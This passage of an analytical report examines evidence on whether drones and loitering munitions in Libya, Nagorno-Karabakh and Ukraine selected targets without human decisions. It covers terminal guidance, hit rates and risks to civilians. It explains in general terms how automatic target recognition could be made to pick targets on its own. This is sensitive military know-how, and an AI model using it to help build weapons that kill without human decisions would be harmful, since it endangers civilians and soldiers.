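Some readers treated the Panel's wording as a firm statement. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opens by saying that a drone that can select its own targets attacked soldiers, and adds "if confirmed" in the next sentence. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, wrote in *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* that the UN had revealed the use of autonomous weapons. Dettmer wrote of "swarm attacks", which the Panel's passage does not mention.

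Zachary Kallenborn, the drone researcher whose article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists helped to set off the coverage, was more careful. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), he says outsiders did not know whether anyone had let the Kargu-2 attack people on its own, "but we know the weapon can." He thought the only real question was whether one operator had decided to switch the function on. His claim that the weapon can do this seems too confident, since outsiders were relying mostly on STM's advertising. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer quoted in the article that Rešlová reproduces, thought that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that nobody necessarily knew whether it had been. He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one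 weapon.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, also declined to endorse the claim. Its *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* calls it "impossible to say" whether the strike crossed the threshold. If the munitions could carry out every step of an attack and tell many kinds of target apart, most definitions of an autonomous weapon would cover them. If they only locked onto objects in their video and followed them, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles. The article's guess is that they fell somewhere in between, and it counts programming the mission as a form of human control. That is fair, but such programming would not make a weapon that picks its own targets semi-autonomous.

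Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thought the argument about a first killing by a robot was misguided. In *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, he asks whether the munition could be used within the laws of war in the place where it was sent. Commanders can mostly avoid the problem of telling fighters from civilians by confining the weapon to an area without civilians. Attacking a retreating army raises a different problem, because the law protects soldiers who are wounded or want to surrender. Software might detect that a man has dropped his rifle, but it would probably miss an internal injury, or a wish to surrender in someone who cannot let go of his weapon. Nasu writes that knowingly using a system that cannot spare such people may amount to an order to give no quarter, which is illegal.

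Nasu nevertheless sees no legal need for a human decision at the moment of each strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross disagreed two months later, in a statement that Rešlová also reprints, and asked states to rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people. Nasu's argument relies mostly on the area and conditions a commander sets before launch. The Panel did not publish the area or the conditions for Libya.

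Even if the claim is true, it does little to explain why human control weakened. The Panel gave no reason for running the munitions without a data link. In the jamming it describes, a Turkish system called Koral disabled Haftar's drones, not the government side's munitions. Speed could have mattered because retreating convoys are moving targets, and the government side's own jammers could have interfered with the link, but both explanations are guesses.

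### Azerbaijan's drones

The war over Nagorno-Karabakh lasted from 27 September to 10 November 2020. Azerbaijan had bought three types of Israeli loitering munition over the preceding years. CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* reports that it acquired the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, a reusable armed drone, only in 2020, perhaps as late as June. A crew on the ground flies the TB2 and decides when to release its small guided bombs. The figures and descriptions in the table come from Bode and Watts.

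| Munition | Estimated stock | Range and endurance | Human role | Signs of further autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harop | 50 | 200 km, 9 hours | Operator selects the target on video | Analysts say it homes in on radars by itself |
| SkyStriker | 100 | 100 km, 1 to 2 hours | Operator designates the target and can abort up to two seconds before impact | Its maker, Elbit, calls it "fully autonomous" |
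| Orbiter 1K | 80 | 100 km, 2.5 hours | Operator flies it or watches its video throughout | Press coverage from 2015 had it scanning an area, detecting a target and destroying it alone |

An Elbit official once described choosing a SkyStriker's target as "really just dragging an icon on the screen". A person still selects the target, but the description doesn't show how long that person looks at it first.

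At the start of the war, Azerbaijan seems to have aimed its loitering munitions mainly at radars and missile launchers. Later it also hit artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. The website Oryx, which counts losses from photographs and film, documented the destruction of Armenian tanks, infantry fighting vehicles, rocket launchers and air defence systems, but did not record which type of loitering munition made each strike. Oryx also found that three SkyStrikers had crashed and been captured.

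Some 4,000 Armenian soldiers died in the war. European Security & Defence (2021), a trade journal, attributes most Armenian casualties to TB2s, Harops and the drones that marked targets for them. Bode and Watts say only that drones and loitering munitions probably caused some of the deaths, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim.

Azerbaijan's defence ministry posted about the drone strikes daily, and the footage played on big screens in Baku. When a reporter asked the presidential adviser Hikmet Hajiyev whether the drones were Israeli, he answered "some of them", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli drones in Azerbaijan raise questions on use in the battlefield*. This publicity makes it easy to establish that the weapons worked, but the government had little reason to publish the misses or show its operators' screens.

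### Did any of them pick a target?

No source on the war directly shows a weapon selecting its own target. The closest evidence comes from the attack on Armenia's air defences. Azerbaijan reportedly fitted old Antonov An-2 biplanes with remote controls and flew them towards the front as bait. According to the analyst Joël Postma, quoted by Bode and Watts, Armenian radars tracked the biplanes, and the Harop picked up the radar signal and dived into its source. Asia Times also reports that a Harop can react to a radar and attack it autonomously.

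If that is how it happened, software selected the radars. But IAI says an operator chooses the Harop's target on video, and Egozi's *The First Loitering Weapon Systems War* also describes a person in the loop. Both accounts could be true, since the Harop may have followed a signal to the site before an operator confirmed the radar on camera. Bode and Watts conclude that the Harop may be technically able to strike without human assessment while armies operate it with a person in the loop. Even if software did select the targets, this would only fall under the old exception for radars, as with the Harpy, and would not involve a machine choosing among vehicles or people.

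In April 2016, during an earlier, brief flare-up of fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, a spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry said that a Harop loitering munition had hit a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven of them. A bus gives off no radar signal for the munition to home in on, so it is more likely that an operator guided it by camera. Bode and Watts think that, without details of the strike, nobody can assess how much control the operator had.

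Dettmer also mentions rumours that Azerbaijan had used Turkish AI drones in 2020. Mitzer and Oliemans (2021), writing on Oryx, list the Kargu among Azerbaijan's loitering munitions. But they published the list in December 2021, more than a year after the war, so it does not prove that Azerbaijan used the Kargu in the war, let alone in an autonomous mode.

### What other armies bought

Azerbaijan's victory made loitering munitions and armed drones more attractive, whether or not a person had chosen every target. Egozi wrote that such munitions had gone from a "luxury" to "almost a baseline demand" for fighting units, though he said the boom had begun about five years earlier. Bode and Watts cite Indian press reports from September 2021 that India's army had ordered more than 100 Indo-Israeli loitering munitions.

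Turkey benefited as well. Crisis Group (2024) credits drones and other equipment from Ankara with helping Azerbaijan retake much of the territory it had lost, and Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports* (2023) found that Turkish armed drones were winning a growing share of the world market. Canada, however, blocked exports of drone parts to Turkey in April 2021, partly because of evidence that Canadian components had turned up in the war, according to The Standard's *Robot wars may have started*. The reports from Libya do not seem to have hurt the Kargu's reputation much. STM's *KARGU and ALPAGU Head to Europe* (2026) announced its first sale to a country in both NATO and the European Union, and put the number of countries using STM's drones at 15.

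Buyers had reasons for choosing drones that had little to do with decision speed. RSIS (2020), a Singaporean school of international studies, suggested that Azerbaijan relied so heavily on drones partly because they cost less than crewed aircraft and risked fewer lives. It put the price of a TB2 at about $5 million, while European Security & Defence put it at $3.5 million. Azerbaijan kept its crewed combat aircraft largely out of the fighting even after it had damaged Armenia's air defences. This suits an explanation based on price better than one based on speed, and it has more to do with whether aircraft carry pilots than with operators' decisions.

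Drones did not win either war alone. The Panel noted that in Libya, Pantsir systems easily shot down the government's TB2s in 2019, and the drones became effective only after Turkey had added air defences, jammers and better intelligence. An army that bought the drones without this support could get worse results than it expected.

The purchases may still affect human control later. Once an army owns hundreds of munitions with cameras and onboard computers, new software can shift target selection from the operator to the munition without replacing the aircraft. STM has already reported a live-fire exercise in which 20 Kargus controlled by one person hit their designated targets. Somebody had still designated the targets, but the operator's attention was divided among 20 munitions.

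### Proving that a weapon acted alone

Most evidence from an attack looks the same whether an operator or a program chose the target. Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Wreckage identifies the type of munition. In either case, film from the munition's camera shows the target, such as a truck, growing larger until the picture cuts out, and people on the ground see a small aircraft dive.

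Radio recordings would be somewhat better evidence of whether a person chose the target. But radio silence in the last seconds could also mean that a person selected the target and lost the link, and terminal guidance completed the attack. Silence from launch to impact would be stronger evidence that the weapon chose its own target, unless the crew had entered the coordinates beforehand. UNIDIR warns that even taking a weapon apart does not always show what it can and cannot do. Finding a capability in the software would not prove that the crew had switched it on for that flight.

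The best evidence of whether a person selected the target would be the mission settings, the ground station's logs and the crew's testimony. The army that launched the weapon controls all of these, and it may want to look law-abiding or technologically advanced. The manufacturer also has a commercial interest in how the weapon is described. Altmann and Sauer propose tamper-resistant records of who selected each target, which would address this problem, but investigators in 2020 had no such records.

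The Libyan claim remains an unverified lead from a UN body with confidential sources. It might be right, but nobody outside can check it. The account that people selected the targets in Nagorno-Karabakh is also less certain, because the films would look the same if Harops had selected some of the radars without human input. Human selection is still the better explanation for most of Azerbaijan's strikes, since it matches how the makers say the munitions work and nobody with inside knowledge has publicly contradicted them.

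A UNIDIR article drew a bolder lesson from Libya, predicting that the first users of lethal autonomous weapons will be those willing to try unreliable ones with little concern for the harm, and that the rich, cautious states developing the technology will come later. This route to losing human control would differ from the arms race among leading powers that Altmann and Sauer feared. A government fighting for its capital with imported munitions fits the description of an early user, but nobody has established whether it let those munitions select their own targets.

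## Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack after a human picks the target

Some drones in Ukraine use terminal guidance, in which a pilot picks the target and software flies the last part of the attack. Outsiders could only guess what the weapons' software did in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, but they know much more about terminal guidance in Ukraine because companies advertise it, soldiers complain about it to reporters, and Russian forces have reportedly intercepted video from a drone that was using it.

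### From the pilot's click to impact

The pilot flies the drone by hand until the target appears on the screen, then marks it. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* lists a soldier, a bunker and an S-300 air defence system as possible targets. The software follows the marked object from one video frame to the next and steers towards it. If jamming or a hill then cuts the radio link, the drone continues the attack.

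Basic trackers follow a patch of the image that contrasts with its surroundings. More advanced ones use machine learning to recognise a type of object, which helps them keep tracking it against a cluttered background, according to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes the intercepted video. The signal drops out several times early in the flight. At 56 seconds, the screen shows that the drone is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Within about six seconds, the status changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies in without further input. If the link had failed permanently before then, the attack would probably have failed. The system also could not aim at a particular weak spot on an armoured vehicle,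 which can decide whether a hit destroys it.

### What the pilot gives up

A person still selects the target, which keeps the drone semi-autonomous as long as the tracker stays on that target. If the software loses a truck behind a tree and picks up the car next to it, the target changes without anyone deciding to change it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the Ukrainian guidance company The Fourth Law, lists better tracking through shadows and treelines among his software's main improvements, which suggests that simpler trackers often lost their targets there.

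Jamming usually ends a hand-flown attack, but a guided drone that has already locked on continues, and nobody can call it off. Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, cites a Le Monde report that The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module takes over for the final 400 to 500 metres. By July 2026, DroneXL (2026) was reporting that a newer drone could lock on from up to 1,000 metres. At an assumed 100 km/h, 500 metres takes 18 seconds and 1,000 metres takes 36. If the link is down and a civilian walks up to the target during that time, the pilot can't stop the attack. While the link holds, pilots may still be able to intervene, since CSIS found that Ukrainian practice lets operators override autonomous functions.

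Pilots who flew drones by hand did not always keep full control to the end either. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, flew with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes how pilots who expected to lose the signal close to the ground climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped that inertia would carry it there. Those pilots also gave up the chance to abort, though probably for a shorter time, and their drones were less accurate.

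Terminal guidance hardly changes the area a weapon searches, because the pilot has already found the target. But a method being tested would increase the time and distance between choosing a target and attacking it. Kyiv Independent watched an American V-BAT reconnaissance drone photograph a civilian car at a training ground and send the pictures to a cheap Ukrainian attack drone, the D4, which set off to find it. Rain blurred the D4's camera, and the drone went off course for about 20 minutes before correcting itself. A person had chosen the car, but someone else could have been sitting in it by the time the drone arrived. The developers hope to use this method over a hundred kilometres or more.

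The number of weapons per person stays the same. Each drone still needs its own pilot until it locks on.

### From a failed fad to mass production

Ukrainian units first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024 and had largely lost interest by June, according to Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the guidance company Twist Robotics. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, he blames another company that sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without any training. Sakharchuk was criticizing a competitor, but the article also reports that soldiers who had paid for disappointing upgrades did not want to pay again.

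In 2024, the Ukrainian military began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, according to CSIS, equal to about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025).

TFL-1 is the best-documented product of this second attempt. When The Fourth Law launched it in July 2025, Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025) reported that it added 10 to 20 percent to the cost of a drone. By November, about 20 brigades were using it, and a module cost $50 to $100. In July 2026, DroneXL reported that tens of thousands of drones with the company's modules were leaving Ukrainian factories each month. Soldiers could order one of these drones, the Kolibri 10 Advance, through the state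 procurement system. Many of these figures come from The Fourth Law and its partners, who were looking for investors and buyers.

Most of Ukraine's FPV drones may well have some form of guidance by now, but the production figures are also consistent with a large share lacking it. Kyiv Independent calls last-mile targeting "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, reports that Ukraine built 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, or about 375,000 a month. Tens of thousands of modules a month would equip between 5 and 25 percent of them. Other companies sell similar systems, and Janes reports that the German government is funding Shrike FPV drones with guidance from one of them, Auterion.

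Large-scale use of the software began on FPV drones in 2025 and on larger fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which hit supply routes far behind the front, in 2026, according to Axe (2026) in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*. The best known of the larger drones is the Hornet, made by Perennial Autonomy, a company founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* says it costs about $5,000 and can fly up to 200 kilometres. Janes reports that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them by September 2026. Amir (2026), in *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*, describes a cheaper guided FPV drone that reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 kilometres away.

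RSIS (2026) cites analysts' assessment that there were 130 medium-range strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. It credits AI guidance with making the drones more resistant to jamming, but also mentions their range and low price. The extent of human control is less clear for the Hornet than for TFL-1, because one analyst quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* believes the Hornet can select its own targets.

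### How often guided drones hit

The Fourth Law says its TFL-1 module makes drones two to four times as effective. Smith (2026), in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*, repeats that range for another model, while Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results* reports the company's claim of a gain of two to five times. DroneXL calculates that even a twofold gain would cut the price of each successful strike by about 40 percent. If the claim is roughly true, armies have a strong reason to buy the module.

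Few people without a commercial interest have published hit rates. Jajcay kept his own count, which covers only hand-flown drones. The other figures come from interviews, the manufacturer or very small samples.

| Who counted | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Jajcay, for his own team | 43% | – |
| People interviewed by CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| One brigade, according to Azhnyuk | 20% | 80% |
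| A frontline unit testing TFL-1, in Velhan's account | – | 10 of 10 |
| A pilot in the Nemesis brigade, in Velhan's account | – | About half of 20 |

The claimed gain depends heavily on how often the drones hit their targets before. Jajcay's team had a hit rate of 43 percent, which could not have improved fourfold because it would have exceeded 100 percent. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of the team's sorties. If guidance had saved all of these, the hit rate would have risen to 74 percent. Also saving the sorties lost to friendly jammers and interference from other drones would have raised it to about 80 percent, still less than double. The rate would have been lower in practice, because some of the saved drones would have carried dud warheads, which spoiled about 10 percent of the team's sorties.

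But Jajcay's baseline may be unusually high. Most of his team's targets had already been hit by a mortar or another drone, so many were probably no longer moving. When he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference, the success rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent.

The CSIS figures are hard to reconcile with one another. CSIS says autonomous navigation makes success three to four times as likely, but an increase from 10 percent to 70 percent is sevenfold. It also says Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point, whereas Jajcay counted only drones that struck the intended target and exploded. Different targets, sectors or definitions could explain part of the gap between the CSIS and Jajcay baselines. CSIS's sources also included manufacturers.

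The Nemesis pilot's figure is the most useful one for TFL-1's hit rate in combat, since it comes from a customer and is not especially flattering. But it is based on only 20 strikes, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. That range includes both no improvement on Jajcay's team and a large improvement.

Comparing a unit's results before and after it buys guidance is difficult because other conditions also change. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator Brave1, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. A unit whose hit rate stayed level after buying guidance might therefore have benefited from it. A fair test would give the same crews guided and unguided drones at random, for similar targets on the same days. None of the published figures comes from such a test.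 Success at the front is even harder to attribute. In *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, an analyst at the British defence institute RUSI credits Ukraine's better results mostly to closer cooperation between drones, infantry and artillery, and only partly to improved use of drones.

In 2025, operators were much less enthusiastic about AI targeting than manufacturers were. Bohdan, a drone pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, called it "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with a vehicle driving over uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, said trees confused the software and that it could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. He found the software most useful when a target was already burning, and in one operation his crew switched it on only after the first hit. An engineer quoted by Velhan said soldiers on foot were particularly hard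 to recognise without better cameras.

Some of these complaints may be out of date. The makers of the Kolibri 10 Advance say it can lock onto a vehicle moving at 80 km/h, though that specification doesn't show how often the drone hits its target.

### Mistakes and civilians

Hit rates don't show what drones strike when they miss their targets, which could be a field, a power line or the wrong car. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software could tell a tank from a human but could not distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. This limitation matters less while a pilot chooses the target, as long as the pilot can see it well enough through a cheap analogue camera.

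Terminal guidance could increase or reduce harm to civilians. It should mean that fewer drones fall in random places after jamming. But a drone that no longer needs its link to the pilot will also complete attacks that the pilot would have called off. Pilots use Hornets to attack supply vehicles on highways around occupied Mariupol, where civilians presumably drive too, so choosing the wrong vehicle could kill civilians.

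The Institute for the Study of War cites a report from a medical facility near Pokrovsk that Russian first-person-view (FPV) drone attacks along highways caused 70 percent of injuries among Ukrainian troops and civilians combined. The figure does not separate guided drones from hand-flown ones, so it doesn't settle whether human control has eroded.

### Jamming, skill and numbers

Jamming is the best-supported reason for the spread of terminal guidance. By Jajcay's figures, 57 of every hundred sorties failed, 31 of them because of enemy jamming. Friendly jamming, interference and dud warheads caused about 16 more failures. If these categories don't overlap, pilot error, flat batteries and everything else caused the remaining ten or so. Axe writes that AI guidance largely solved the jamming problem after Jajcay had left.

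The video signal seems to be the weakest part of the link between pilot and drone. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* found that interference with the control signal had not disabled Ukraine's small-drone fleet, but that video remained a serious vulnerability for both sides. Pilots who lose the video can't aim, even if their commands still reach the drone. Terminal guidance avoids this problem because its software uses the camera image on board the drone.

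Hills and buildings can also cut a drone's link to its operator, even without jamming. Jajcay's drones lost their connection near the ground, sometimes because the target was on the far side of a tall building. Azhnyuk has promoted last-mile guidance as a way past the radio horizon since at least 2024, in an interview quoted by Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Last-mile guidance would therefore be of some use even to an army that faced no jamming, so this cause is better described as "lost links" than as "jamming".

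A second reason, though harder to measure, is that software that handles the hardest part of the flight makes a mediocre pilot more useful. A basic Ukrainian course takes about five weeks, and Jajcay thought that real proficiency could take months. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate systems with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. That probably describes the guided mode more than the whole job, because somebody still has to fly a TFL-1 drone to the point where it can lock on.

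Automated guidance also helps an army with too few people. The Kyiv Independent cites a common estimate that Russia has about three times Ukraine's manpower. If guidance doubles a pilot's hit rate, the same number of pilots can destroy twice as many targets without supervising more drones at once. A shortage of operators can thus encourage automation even before automation lets each operator control more weapons.

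Faster decisions explain very little about FPV drone attacks on ground targets. Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from request to strike in ideal conditions, and sometimes waited up to half an hour for a free radio frequency. Compared with these delays, the seconds a commander spends approving an attack hardly matter, and terminal guidance doesn't remove the approval step.

Government rewards may also have sped up adoption. Ukrainian units earn points for confirmed strikes and spend them on equipment. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* reports that units get an extra point for hits made with guidance. Some crews may therefore choose guided drones for the points, whatever they think of the software. Bondar also suspects that much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones is marketing, since companies need to set their products apart.

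### Interceptors and the case for speed

Speed matters much more when the target is another aircraft. Russia launches large numbers of Shahed-type attack drones at Ukraine, and Ukraine increasingly uses small, fast interceptor drones to destroy them. Molloy reports that Ukraine built 100,000 interceptors in 2025 and supplied about 1,500 a day in early 2026. After a very large Russian attack in May 2026, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister credited interceptors with shooting down around 30 percent of Russian attack drones.

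Most Ukrainian interceptor drones still relied on a pilot to steer them in late 2025. Azhnyuk, whose other company was developing its own interceptor, said then that Ukrainian models generally lacked the AI in Merops, an American system. This began to change in 2026. The Litavr, made by the Ukrainian company F-Drones, has had terminal guidance as standard since March. Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* describes the system, which can highlight a target up to 2 kilometres away. The operator confirms the target by eye and presses a button marked "Intercept", and the drone flies towards the target. The pilot can still control the thrust and detonate the warhead.

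If the video and the pilot's correction together take a fifth of a second to travel, a Litavr at its top speed of 300 km/h will move about 17 metres before it responds. An FPV drone at 100 km/h would move less than 6. Russian drones have also started to manoeuvre when an interceptor approaches, which makes any delay a bigger problem. In an interview relayed by Aeronaut, Azhnyuk says the main difficulty is steering, rather than recognising a drone in the sky, and that steering gets harder with speed, thin air, strong winds and the turbulence behind the target.

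This is good evidence that speed can make software replace a person in steering, but not that it has done so in deciding to attack, because the Litavr's operator still approves each target. Radar usually warns the crew early of an incoming Shahed, so they need software more to steer in the last few seconds of the chase than to choose the target.

Ukraine is even moving some pilots further away. Molloy dates the first confirmed interception of this kind by a remotely operated drone to 24 March 2026. The following month, Ukraine's defence minister announced plans to expand a system that lets operators fly interceptors from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. A longer connection usually adds delay, but Ukraine evidently thinks the delay is worth accepting to keep pilots safe and available across a large country.

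Interceptors may stop requiring human approval sooner than other drones. Censor.NET describes terminal guidance as an intermediate stage for many manufacturers on the way to full autonomy. A soldier told Molloy that all the producers were working towards it but were "not there yet". The shortage of pilots gives them a reason to pursue it. There is also less reason to require human approval when the target is an unmanned munition, as with the Phalanx, although a mistake could bring down a friendly drone or a crewed aircraft.

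### Drones on a cable

Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming while leaving the pilot in control. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so jammers can't affect the signal. As long as the cable holds, the pilot can change targets or break off the attack until the moment of impact.

Ukrainians experimented with fibre-optic drones in 2022, but the cable was expensive. A participant in Molloy's study recalled paying $1,000 for 500 metres. Russian forces were using the drones in the field by March 2024 and scaled up faster than Ukraine. In January 2026, both sides typically flew them 15 to 25 kilometres. Later reports described flights of 40 to 50 kilometres and Russian attempts to reach 65. The drones can enter places where radio-controlled drones lose their signal, such as basements and tunnels. Some land beside a road and wait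 for hours until a vehicle passes. These spend much longer near their targets than ordinary FPV drones do, but the pilot can watch and abort the attack throughout.

Vitaliy Goncharuk, a technology executive who once chaired Ukraine's artificial intelligence committee, told Euromaidan Press that flying drones by cable had proved far more effective than AI targeting, which often failed in unusual situations. The same 2025 article reported that Ukrainian military operators often preferred cable too. Both armies faced heavy jamming, and many crews were happy to keep flying the drone themselves when they had a link the enemy couldn't jam, which counts against the idea that people are too slow.

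The spool of fibre-optic cable is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive and flies more slowly. The cable can snag on trees or break, and the pilot can't easily circle a target or turn back. In the forests of Kursk, Russian drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Several pilots Jajcay spoke to resisted using fibre-optic drones because they disliked how the drones handled rather than because they objected to making the decisions themselves.

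Kyiv Independent describes Ukraine as far less reliant on cable-guided drones than Russia, but doesn't give a percentage. Price may now matter more than jamming when units choose between cable and software. In 2025, Jajcay estimated that 10 kilometres of cable roughly doubled the cost of a drone. By May 2026, the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from about $300 to $2,500. Both armies imported most of their cable from China. An ordinary radio-controlled FPV drone cost as little as $350, and a TFL-1 module no more than $100. A unit flying 50 kilometres through jamming can therefore save more than $2,000 per drone by using a module instead of cable, but the pilot gives up control over the last few hundred metres.

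## Reports of drones in Ukraine that pick their own targets

A pilot still has to mark the target for a drone with terminal guidance. Since 2023, manufacturers, officials and soldiers have described drones in Ukraine that pick their own targets, and in 2026 specialists took apart the wreckage of one that had killed three civilians. Many of these claims come from people who were selling a drone or accusing an enemy.

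### From following an object to finding one

A basic tracker follows whatever the pilot marks, whether that is a tank or a haystack. For automatic target recognition, engineers must first train a neural network on many labelled pictures of, say, tanks and trucks. In flight, the network scans each frame, draws a box around anything that resembles one of these classes, and scores how close the resemblance is.

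The box may appear on the pilot's screen only as a suggestion. But a programmer can add a rule that makes the software pass the box to the tracker if the drone is inside a certain area, the object belongs to a listed class and the score is high enough. The attack then continues as it would after a pilot's click, with the same camera, tracker and steering. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, calls this step "more a doctrinal decision than an engineering breakthrough".

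Some drones would need technical changes, as well as a new rule, before they could pick their own targets. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes the Molniya, a Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood that initially cost about $300. The standard version follows a high-contrast moving object that the operator has locked onto, and it can't tell an armoured vehicle from anything else. To look for targets, it would need a trained network and probably a stronger computer. If a drone already carries a strong enough computer, a software update is enough. Gerald Mako warns in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that armies write rules for a weapon before they buy it, but an update a week later can greatly expand what it does.

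Reports differ on how well drones recognise targets. CSIS found that the average recognition range in combat had grown from 300 metres to one kilometre. But a Ukrainian manufacturer cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) said the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Cheap cameras may explain the difference, since a target only a few pixels wide is hard to detect. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press, for *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that human pilots could spot.

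Software that mistakes a tractor for a tank can kill a farmer, a more serious error than missing an opportunity to hit a tank. In an invented example, a road carries 10 military and 100 civilian vehicles, and the software marks 80 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly marks 5 percent of the civilian ones. Five of its 13 marks, more than a third, are then civilian vehicles. In an emptied strip near the front with the same 10 military vehicles but only two civilian cars, about one mark in 80 would be wrong. A commander could therefore reasonably trust the software in the emptied strip but not on the road.

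### The Saker Scout and the Lancet

The Saker Scout is a Ukrainian quadcopter that can carry three kilograms of explosives up to 12 kilometres. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced the drone's approval on 4 September 2023, according to Kyiv Post. Militarnyi's *Drones with artificial intelligence will perform combat missions* relays the ministry's description, in which the software recognises enemy equipment, even under camouflage, and sends the coordinates to a command post, where people decide what to do.

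In October, New Scientist reported that Ukraine was also using the Scout in an autonomous attack mode. According to The Decoder, the magazine called this the first confirmed use of a "killer robot". The drone reportedly attacked objects such as tanks, not people, and there were no confirmed casualties. DroneXL (2023) described use of this mode as minimal. The claim seems to be based on the company's account, and the ministry did not mention such attacks in its description.

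Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine deploying attack drones without human oversight?* called the excitement about soldiers dying without a direct human command "somewhat spurious", since artillery shells have much the same effect. The comparison is fair for the casualties, but a gunner decides where to aim a shell, whereas the Scout's software would decide which vehicle to hit.

Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition that costs around $50,000, gained a similar reputation the same month. *Russian forces use new drone that autonomously identifies targets* (Ivashkiv, 2023) relayed an assessment that Russian forces had begun testing a version that could identify different types of target. The Institute for the Study of War later described footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved and hit a pile of debris.

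According to Bondar, people at a ground station select the Lancet's target and send the drone coordinates and pictures. One operator said he could switch on an AI feature for the final approach. So in practice, the Lancet looks like another weapon with terminal guidance.

### What Ukraine found inside the V2U

The evidence is better for the V2U, a Russian loitering munition with a three-kilogram warhead, because Ukraine has recovered examples. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, published findings on 9 June 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes HUR as saying that the drone's key feature is "its ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence".

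The V2U carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can run a neural network without an outside connection. It also had a high-quality camera, a downward-facing laser sensor and a 128-gigabyte drive. HUR thought the drone could navigate despite jamming by comparing the ground below with stored images. After a similar discovery in a Shahed drone, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the modules are consumer products and unavailable in Russia. Resellers evidently supply them there anyway.

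Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the V2U's first known combat use to February 2025, in the Sumy region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone and radio expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, estimated in May 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day. These early V2Us had a modem and a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile provider, so a pilot could fly them manually. Their parts show that they could run recognition software, but not whether the software or a pilot chose any particular target.

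In the best-known V2U attack, reported by Beskrestnov, a group of seven struck the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. He said the drones detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, flew in a circle and then dived. Bondar treats the attack as evidence that the drones selected targets autonomously and even made decisions as a group. But V2Us recovered in June and July still contained modems, so an operator could have chosen the market as a target.

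Long War Journal is more cautious. If the targets were civilian and software did choose them, the software may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones. Russian developers may also have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles, since soldiers on both sides drive them.

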